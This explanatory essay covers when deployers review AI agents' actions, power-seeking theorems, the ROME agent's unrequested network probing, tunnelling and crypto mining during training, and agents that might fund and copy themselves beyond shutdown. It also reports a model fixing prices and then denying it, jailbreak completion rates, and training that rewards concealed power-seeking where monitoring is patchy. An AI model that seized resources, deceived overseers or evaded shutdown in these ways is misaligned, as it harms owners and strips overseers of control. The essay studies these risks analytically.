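A company that runs an agent (the deployer) has to decide which actions a person should check. Ignoring everything except money, review pays the deployer if

q · p · f · L > c

where *p* is the chance that an action contains a serious error, *q* is the chance that review catches it, *L* is the total loss from an uncaught error, *f* is the share of that loss that falls on the deployer, and *c* is the cost of reviewing one action.

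Suppose an agent pays suppliers' bills. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends two minutes on each payment, so review costs $2 per payment. One payment in 10,000 contains a serious error, and the average error costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $5 per payment. If the deployer bears all of that loss (*f* = 1), review saves it money when 5*q* is greater than 2, which means the reviewer must catch more than 40% of errors. If the deployer bears only a fifth (*f* = 0.2) and the rest falls on suppliers, customers or strangers, its expected loss is $1 per payment. Even a reviewer who caught every error would then save the deployer only $1 per payment, less than the $2 that review costs.

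The table shows the totals for a million payments, with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors.

| | No review | Review of every payment |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught errors | 100 | 20 |
| Losses to everyone | $5 million | $1 million |
| Cost of review | $0 | $2 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $5 million | $3 million |
| Deployer's cost if *f* = 1 | $5 million | $3 million |
| Deployer's cost if *f* = 0.2 | $1 million | $2.2 million |

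At *f* = 0.2, the deployer saves $1.2 million by skipping review, and everyone together loses $2 million.

Review can also come to cost more than it saves, even for a deployer that bears every loss. If a better model makes errors ten times rarer, the expected loss falls to 50 cents per payment, less than the $2 cost of a review. If the deployer then stops reviewing and makes twenty times as many payments, 200 errors go uncaught, compared with 20 when people checked every payment. Skipping review is still reasonable, since reviewing 20 million payments would cost $40 million and prevent $8 million in losses. More reliable agents can therefore lead to more unreviewed harm in total.

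Automated checks have a similar effect. If a program first catches half of the errors, *p* falls to one in 20,000 for the payments that a person would see, and that person now has to catch more than 80% of the remaining errors, which are also likely to be the subtle ones. A sensible deployer would have a person review the $400,000 payment to a new supplier but not the monthly phone bill. How well this sorting works depends on how well the deployer can estimate *L* in advance. That is hard for actions such as changing a permission or copying a credential, where the loss depends on what happens later.

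*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a rough picture of developers' choices in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the person who wrote them reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of changes from operators of agent fleets. Some of this difference predates the agents, because only about 50% of changes from the same kind of operator were reviewed in early 2024. The smaller overall gap between AI and non-AI changes disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific accounts.

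### How liability and insurance change the deployer's share

Liability law is the most direct way to raise *f*. Under strict liability, the deployer would pay for the harm its agent does even if it had been careful, and *f* would approach 1. The test for negligence is similar to the formula. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner was negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the resulting loss. A deployer that skips the $2 review in the table would fail this test, because the review prevents $4 of expected losses. It would owe the full $50,000 only if the victim could discover that an agent had caused the loss and show that review would probably have caught the error. If only one victim in five could do that, *f* would return to 0.2.

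A company also can't lose more than it has. Suppose the average error costs $50,000 because 999 in 1,000 are harmless and one costs $50 million. A deployer with $10 million in assets would go bankrupt and leave the other $40 million unpaid. It would therefore bear only one fifth of the loss, even under strict liability that courts enforce perfectly. If its agents can reach other companies' systems, a small deployer could cause a loss many times greater than its assets.

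Insurance would cover those victims, but it can weaken the deployer's reason to be careful. With a $10,000 deductible on a $50,000 loss, *f* is 0.2 again. The insurer now has the incentive to push for review, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves the insurer $3.20 per payment and the deployer 80 cents. Deployers will gain from reviewing if the insurer cuts their premium by more than $1.20 per payment in return, and the insurer will gain too as long as the discount stays below $3.20.

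That requires the insurer to know whether review really happens, which may be difficult. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which controls an outsider could identify. Forty documents clearly showed how the agent used tools, and 37 clearly showed how someone monitored it. Only 6 made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent, 4 whether the reviewer was independent of the agent, and 2 how to recover from an error. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish. An insurer can demand private records, but a customer or victim usually can't.

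Courts may also make developers bear some of the loss. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The allegation alone doesn't change *f* much, but a ruling for the coalition would, because developers set the defaults that thousands of deployers leave unchanged.

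### Competition between developers

A cautious developer can lose customers to less cautious rivals, and Anthropic changed its rules partly because of this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a published framework for deciding which safeguards more capable models need. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready, but version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

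A reasonable argument for this change is that if one developer stops while equally capable rivals continue, dangerous models will arrive at about the same time, and the developer that cared enough to stop will have less money and influence when they do. But several developers can be in this position at once. When the race is close, none of them has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to pause.

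In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. When the company went public two months later, he pledged to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as more guarded. He says Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but makes the rest of its proposed slowdown conditional on action across the industry. He also reports that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that, in the same document, Anthropic warns investors that this use of AI could make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work.

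Fixed costs add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due within a year averages $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the company owes much of the total whether or not its customers use the computers. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale raised another $81.3 billion, so it could afford a months-long pause better than most companies could. Its founders also control just over half the votes, so other shareholders would have trouble preventing a pause.

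### What pushes the other way

Usage-based pricing also gives developers a reason to be careful, because customers who pay as they go can leave quickly. The analyst in Morningstar's interview describes Anthropic's revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Five customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. If an agent leaked one of those companies' data, the customer could switch to another model, and frameworks that connect to several models would make switching easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, so concern about reputation, or about the danger itself, can outweigh lost time.

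Concern for their reputation gives companies the strongest incentive to prevent failures that people notice and can trace to them. The incentive is much weaker when an agent quietly keeps a credential it shouldn't have, especially if the owner got the finished work and has no reason to investigate.

Customers are also cautious about cost. By June, some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their company's use of AI, although 60% expected investment to rise over the next year. Tight budgets can shorten runs, but they can also discourage review. At the company studied by He and colleagues, each pull request used $19 of tokens. Two minutes of a reviewer's time would add about a tenth to that, and carefully reviewing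 a large change could easily cost more than the tokens.

Failed projects are a stronger check, because the deployer bears most of the loss. OpenAI's agents, for example, still fail about 65% of the time on its research tasks of four to eight hours. At that rate, a $20 review is worthwhile even if an unnoticed failure costs only $100, as long as the reviewer catches about a third of the failures. The formula predicts that people will keep checking difficult work, where agents often fail, and will stop checking routine actions that almost always succeed, including payments, logins and changes to settings. A rare error in one of these actions can cost far more than a failed research task.

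The companies that profit most from AI seem to have kept human checks. Tinkoff and colleagues looked separately at the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their company's operating earnings and describe its value as significant. These respondents were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must validate a model's output, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions. However, the group included only 92 people, who described their own practices. Successful companies may also have more money for controls, so the survey can't show that the controls contributed to the profits.

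## Why an agent might take more resources than its task allows

Skipping review does harm only if agents sometimes take more than their owners gave them. Suppose the agent building the bakery's website finds the key to another customer's server and uses it. This could happen for any of four reasons. Extra computing power helps with almost any goal, so an agent that plans well might take it whatever it was working on. Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, regardless of how it did so. The owner may have asked it to take the extra computing power. Or people may have kept copying whichever agents earned the most, including some that earned more by taking things. The same tool call would appear in the log in all four cases, but they need different remedies. For instance, an agent that refuses improper requests would not use the key at its owner's request, but it might still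 use it out of a habit learned in training.

### Resources help with most goals

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) summarizes their reasoning. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it has been destroyed, so almost any goal gives it a reason to survive. Money, information and computing power also help with almost any goal. Bostrom called intermediate goals like these convergent because they raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goal could therefore predict some of its intermediate ones.

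Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into a theorem. A small case shows the idea. An agent can *stay*, which leads to one end state, or *expand*, which lets it pick any one of three others. We draw the value of each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent then goes to the best one. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest value, and three of them require expanding, so

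P(expanding is best) = 3/4

With *n* end states on the larger side, the probability is n/(n + 1).

The draws don't have to be independent. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four end states, and 18 of them put the highest value on the larger side. Turner and colleagues count in the same way, taking any reward function (a rule that gives each state a value) and shuffling its values among the states in every possible way. They prove that if the larger set of end states contains a copy of the smaller one, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the larger set as favor the smaller.

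They also define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onward, and E is the average over reward functions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 after staying and 3/4 after expanding, because the best of three draws averages 3/4.

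This reasoning matters most for shutdown. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can still reach many, so most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. Similarly, in Pac-Man, staying alive is best under most reward functions over the game's states, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees everything relevant and always chooses optimally. The result about end states also requires the agent to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. An action that leads to more power can also be optimal for fewer reward functions. In a counterexample from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of reward functions,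 because seeking power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

The small case also leaves out costs. If expanding costs *c* and values are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it is best becomes

P = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

At a cost of 0.2, the probability is 55%, and at 0.25 it is almost exactly half. A moderate penalty, or a moderate risk of someone noticing, would cancel the advantage of having three options instead of one. That advantage also depends on the options differing in value to the agent. If a bakery's website runs equally well on any of three additional servers, their values are identical and the probability falls to 1/2 even at zero cost.

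### Whether this applies to trained models

We can't directly infer what a trained language model will do from a theorem about what maximizes a reward function. Developers train models to be helpful, so their goals aren't random, and they aren't perfect optimizers either. Turner himself argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a model during training, but the trained model need not pursue reward. He asked why an AI would seize the button that delivers its reward if training never reinforced thoughts about doing so.

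Philosophers have raised other doubts. According to Tarsney, Thorstad concludes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* offers a decent reply to the point about perfect optimization, because it covers agents that are not even approximately optimal. Their argument depends on whether changing an agent's goal changes its choice. If many changes to the goal switch the agent from staying to expanding, and few switch it back, then most goals lead to expanding. This can be true even of an agent that often makes mistakes.

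*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the point about random goals. Training rules out many goals but usually leaves more than one that fits everything the agent did. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted its behavior in training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

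Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or reach *n* states that it could revisit indefinitely. Suppose a goal that fits its training makes shutdown the best choice, which means the goal values shutdown above each of the *n* other states. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of any one of these states produces a new goal under which the agent avoids shutdown. The new goal also fits the training, because none of these states came up in it. Each goal that favors shutdown therefore has at least *n* counterparts that oppose it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown, which is again 3/4 when there are three such states.

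This answers the objection only under the strong assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have learned a goal, that goal must be a random pick from those that fit its training, and nothing from training can be reachable from the new situation. The last assumption seems wrong for an agent that finds a stray key while building a website. It is still working with files and commands like those it saw in training, so what it learned there probably still affects its choices. The proof would fit better if an agent were suddenly in a situation quite unlike any before.

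Tarsney defends a weaker version of the original claim. He shows that having more options is convergent in several precise senses, but also that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, because it guarantees success, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome rather than 1/3. We can't say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

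He concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome would help achieve almost any goal. It is much less predictive where seizing power is risky and even the most powerful have rivals. Today's agents are closer to the second situation, so it seems more useful to ask whether a particular resource would help with their task, and what the downsides would be. More computing power often would help on a long project, because it lets an agent run more tests, retry failed steps and start more sub-agents.

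### Training can reward any route that works

An agent that has no general interest in resources could still learn to take them if doing so raised its scores. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a program scores a model's attempts, makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the push that training gives to an action *a* is

push on *a* = π(a) · (Q(a) − V)

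where π(a) is the chance that the model takes the action, Q(a) is the average score of runs in which it does, and V is the average score of all runs. The formula makes no distinction between permitted and forbidden actions.

Suppose an agent passes its tests in 50% of runs overall, but in 60% of the rare runs in which it borrows a server without permission. Training makes borrowing more common because those runs score above average. If reviewers catch a fraction *d* of the borrowing and give those runs a score of zero, the average score for borrowing falls to 0.6(1 − *d*), and training discourages borrowing once *d* exceeds one sixth. Even patchy monitoring could therefore train the behavior away, provided the agent can't tell which runs people are monitoring. If it can, training still encourages borrowing in the unmonitored runs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022)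 warns that penalties for visible power-seeking could inadvertently reward doing it discreetly.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Borrowing the server would be an example if the designers meant the agent to manage without one. An agent that does this takes resources only to raise its score, so it should stop taking them when they no longer affect the score. On average, training makes an action neither more nor less likely if the action has no effect on the score, however often the agent takes it. This makes the best-known case of an agent taking resources during training hard to interpret.

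### The ROME case

The case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team at Alibaba about an agent model called ROME. ROME is fairly small. It has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with about 3 billion active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The team started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained it further on about 800 billion tokens, including recordings of stronger models at work. They then fine-tuned it on roughly a million examples, mostly of agents doing tasks. For reinforcement learning, they narrowed some 60,000 candidate tasks to about 2,000 of moderate difficulty, each with tests to check the result. They withheld the test files until the agent had finished so it couldn't tailor its work to them.

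Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred irregularly over multiple runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself. In one episode, it opened a connection that could have given an outside computer a way into Alibaba's systems. The team also found that processors meant for training had mined cryptocurrency.

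*Let It Flow* states that the tasks neither requested nor required any of this. The team inferred that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to take hazardous, unauthorized actions spontaneously, and they called these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use. That phrase could mean either useful steps toward a goal or by-products. It is also unclear which model was responsible. The report attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, but it describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, a stage at which the team ran several models.

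Some news stories gave ROME a motive for mining cryptocurrency. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* noted that the behavior wasn't necessary for the task but also described mining as a way to achieve a high score. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* claimed no motive, which is the most accurate reading. The team's account contains no reasoning by the agent about needing money or computing power, and no evidence that the episodes with mining scored higher. Mining also used up processor time, so it could have gained the agent computing power only if the agent spent the proceeds on it, and the team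 reports no such plan.

Others have proposed more ordinary explanations. A commenter on *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that the outside connection would have been very useful to an attacker but nearly useless to an agent already inside Alibaba's systems. According to a follow-up post on X, which forum users attributed to Alibaba, a model that was supposed to investigate abnormal processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If that is true, the mining was a misguided attempt at the task, though this wouldn't explain the outside connection.

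If the team read their logs correctly, ROME is decent evidence that an agent can take unauthorized actions during training without being asked to, but it is weak evidence for any particular cause. Reward hacking would explain the mining only if mining could raise the agent's score, and the team describes no way it could. A general drive for resources would fit somewhat better, but so would a malicious software package.

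### Requests and selection

Other agents take resources because a user asks them to, so a developer can't prevent this by removing an agent's own drive for resources. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentHarm, a test in which GPT-4o with tools completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when asked directly and 73% with a standard set of prompts designed to defeat refusals. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

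Vague requests are harder to classify. If the bakery's owner writes "make the site fast, whatever it takes", she probably doesn't want the agent to break into a server, but her wording makes that more likely. Axios mentions an OpenClaw agent that decided "without prompting" to find a job. An investigator would want to read its standing instructions and stored notes before attributing that to a drive for money, since a line in either about being useful or covering its own costs could have led to the decision.

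Li and colleagues classify harmful requests, reward hacking and resource acquisition as separate risks, and their data give some support for distinguishing the first two. They ran twelve models on four safety tests covering harmful requests, hidden malicious instructions and misaligned goals, a category that includes reward hacking. If safety were a single trait, the tests should have ranked the models similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is consistent with chance. Four tests are too few to rule out a common factor, but a model that refuses harmful requests could still do badly on other safety tests.

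Copying could also spread the behavior even if no individual agent had a drive for resources. Suppose 1% of agents take extra resources and earn a little more as a result, and owners copy them 10% more often each month than other agents. The ratio of these agents to others would grow by 10% each month, from 1:99 to 1:1 after about four years. If owners copied them twice as often as other agents, this would take seven months. It would happen faster if agents could pay for their own copies. Owners who discover the cause of the extra earnings may delete these agents, but the HarnessRisk tests suggest that many owners wouldn't notice, because agents often finished the owner's job while doing something unsafe. This is a conjecture about agents, though the arithmetic is the same for any trait that spreads by copying.

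### Telling a general drive from reward hacking

A single incident rarely shows whether an agent has a general drive for resources, because it could take a server for many reasons. A better test would separate a resource's effect on the score from its usefulness for other goals. Researchers could plant fake keys in a sandbox, such as one to a file that raises the score on the current task but is useless afterward, and another to a large computing account that can't affect the score.

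| What researchers vary | General drive for resources | Narrow reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A key that only raises the score | Little extra interest | Agent takes it |
| A key to computing power that can't affect the score | Agent takes it | Agent leaves it |
| The agent already has full marks | Taking continues | Taking stops |
| Retraining with the scoring flaw fixed | Taking mostly persists | Taking fades |

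The second row is the most informative, particularly if the agent takes several unrelated kinds of resource on tasks unlike its training and later uses them for something else. Krakovna and Kramar also think an account of an agent's goals should predict its behavior in new situations. Testing unfamiliar resources would also help rule out habit as the explanation. Live Science suggests that ROME's training data may have included material on mining, so the agent might have been repeating a familiar pattern that served no purpose. Such a habit should show up with mining software but not with unused cloud credits, for example.

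Such tests need many runs. If an agent takes the useless key once in 1,000 runs, researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers could learn more from past incidents with much less work. For ROME, it would help to know whether the runs with mining scored higher than other runs on the same tasks, who controlled the account that received the money, and whether the agent ever tried to spend it. In the Hugging Face attack, METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which looks more like reward hacking. Li and colleagues find that existing safety tests mostly cover outside pressure, such as malicious users and planted instructions, and cover risks that originate in the agent itself much less.

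## Whether agents can pay for their own operation

An agent that takes a stray server key still depends on whoever pays for the model behind it, and stops if they close the account. A self-funding agent, which earns enough to pay for its own operation and controls the money, would keep running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that such an agent would have to earn money, hold it, buy computing power with it, and copy itself to other machines so that no single host could shut it down. It would also have to work without supervision and adapt as conditions change. They consider such agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that none exists yet.

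The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were nowhere near paying for their own operation. As ITWeb points out, they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. ITWeb also argues that companies can already buy everything a self-funding agent needs, so the remaining work is procurement rather than research. This is about right for wallets and servers, but nobody can buy an agent that reliably makes a profit, and there is little evidence that agents can do so.

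### Earning more than it costs to run

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_model + C_tools + C_cloud + C_fees + C_retries

E[R] is the average revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs are for model calls, outside tools, servers, payment fees and work wasted on failed attempts.

Breaking even on average would not keep an agent running for long. Suppose its balance starts at $50 and rises or falls by $10 each day. If gains and losses are equally likely, it will eventually run out of money. If it gains on 55% of days, it makes $1 a day on average but still has a 37% chance of ever running out. With $200 in reserve, that chance falls to about 2%. So an agent needs savings as well as a profit. If it instead relies on an owner to top up its balance after bad weeks, it isn't really self-funding.

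There is little direct evidence of agents earning money. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post in which someone reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, so an agent like this might make a small profit. But the earnings figure is one person's account, and the platform that paid the $200 could change its rules at any time. ROME's cryptocurrency mining adds little evidence, since there is no sign that the agent could spend the proceeds.

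Freelance work would be a steadier source of income. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that uses real freelance projects such as game development and architectural design, the agent Manus succeeded 2.5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that spends $5 on each attempt would break even if successful projects paid $200 each. Many freelance jobs pay more than that, so the agent might be able to afford its failed attempts. The bigger problem is that 39 out of 40 clients would get unusable work, and a freelance platform would probably suspend the account long before the agent had worked for 40 clients. Newer models presumably fail less often.

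### Agents that run shops

The best-documented attempts to have agents earn money are the shops that Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, have set up since 2025. In the first phase of Project Vend, they put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office and named the agent Claudius. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could take notes, search the web and talk to customers on Slack. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

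Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better tools and additional machines in New York and London, in which weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and it could always see what it had paid for each item. A second agent, the chief executive Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of its blind spots.

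Claudius was still easy to fool. Until an employee stepped in, it and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. Wall Street Journal reporters ran another version in their newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon financially ruined, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

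Even in its profitable weeks, Claudius was far from self-funding. It could pay suppliers only through a person. People also stocked the shelves and delivered the goods, and Anthropic doesn't mention charging the shop for the models that ran it.

Andon Labs then tried a full-size store. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a San Francisco shop on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and hired two employees. But people signed the lease and helped with permits, and Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports. The founders had told reporters they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays an SFGate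 report, describes the shop in September as having no customers and losing money fast. A Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to another agent started much better, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but two weeks of strong business don't show that it covers its rent.

Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. Astra's profit of about $15,000 is $1.71 an hour over the year, which would cover a model that cost $1 an hour to run continuously but not one that cost $2. A vending business needs only a few decisions a day, so the actual operating cost could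 be much lower. Qu and colleagues say that few tests measure revenue and operating cost together, so it is hard to say which agents would earn more than they cost to run.

In the simulation, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. In a version where several agents compete at one location, Opus 4.6, which had been instructed to maximize profits at all costs, fixed prices with its rivals, directed them to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Anyone who wanted an agent to support itself would probably give it a similar instruction, and Qu and colleagues warn that such an agent may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work.

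### Holding money and authorizing payments

An agent can't open a bank account. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, explains that banks require government identification and card networks require a registered business, and an agent has neither. A cryptocurrency wallet requires only a cryptographic key, which software can generate instantly. Whoever holds the key controls the money. An agent's owners usually keep a key of their own, so they can empty the wallet at any time. However, some developers run agents inside secure hardware that generates the key and never reveals it, even to the developers.

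Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can switch off a wallet at the level of the blockchain. However, the company that issues USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Agents need a stable currency, and in practice they nearly always use USDC. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain-analytics company TRM Labs, finds that USDC accounts for 99.6% of the value moved through x402, the most widely used payment system for agents. An agent could hold other cryptocurrencies instead, but it would then risk losing the money it needs to operate when prices fell.

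A payment through x402 takes place inside an ordinary web request:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a search result.
2. The server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price and where to send it.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A third company, the facilitator, checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network fee.
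5. The server sends the result.

The signature proves only that someone with the key agreed to pay. Hodge points out that no person reviews the payment at any stage, so there is no obvious place to add the usual safeguards, such as a confirmation step or a temporary hold. An owner who wants limits has to build them into the wallet or the harness.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses the separate problem of whether a person authorized a purchase. It uses three kinds of signed records, called mandates: one for what the user wants and on what terms, one for the exact items and price, and one for authorizing the payment. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded goods for employees, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and said its owner had let it buy one thing for under $5. A signed mandate would let a seller verify a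 claim like that. AP2 works with cards and bank transfers as well as digital tokens, so it suits agents that spend an owner's money. A self-funding agent has no owner to sign a mandate and would have to use something like x402.

Neither system establishes who is responsible when a purchase goes wrong. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says it could be the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the model's developer or the merchant, and finds no clear legal precedent. The rules for disputing a charge are also designed for a single identifiable order, whereas agents may make thousands of payments an hour to other agents.

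### How much agents really buy

Hodge counts 198.9 million payments through x402 between May 2025 and September 2026, worth $52.7 million. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports similar totals from Chainalysis, another blockchain-analytics company. Chainalysis found that 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less and that the largest category of purchase was the use of AI models, which a self-funding agent would need to buy.

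However, most of these payments probably have nothing to do with agents buying things. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced all 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain for x402, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They found that 21% were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which might be deliberate inflation or a company's internal bookkeeping. The remaining 15% reached someone outside the payer's group. Facilitators cover the network fees, so an operator can make millions of payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that making the same number of payments would cost about $356,000 in fees.

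At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was not provably manufactured, and Ling and colleagues could trace only $188,000 to a service they could name. Hodge instead removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months, looked like the work of agents rather than ordinary scripts. The range may be too low because Hodge's tests classify an agent as a script if it keeps paying one service the same price.

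Payments have not clearly been growing either. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted $639,000 in payments on Base in the 30 days before early August 2026, less than half the average monthly rate in Ling and colleagues' period. They also found 84,314 sellers but only 16,892 buyers. Hodge estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. An agent that runs continuously at $2 an hour needs about $1,460 a month, so all of that spending would support between three and seven agents. Agents therefore could not yet fund themselves from each other's spending alone, but they might be able to if they also earned money from people.

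### Spore.fun and funding by tokens

Some agents have already covered their own operating costs for a while, though not by selling anything useful. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts. Each agent issues a token, a new cryptocurrency that people buy mainly in the hope that its price will rise. The agent spends the proceeds on computing power and, if it does well enough, starts successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) summarizes an earlier study of Spore.fun, which documented agents surviving and dying out under real market pressure, exploiting quirks of the platform, and diverging in behavior from one generation to the next.

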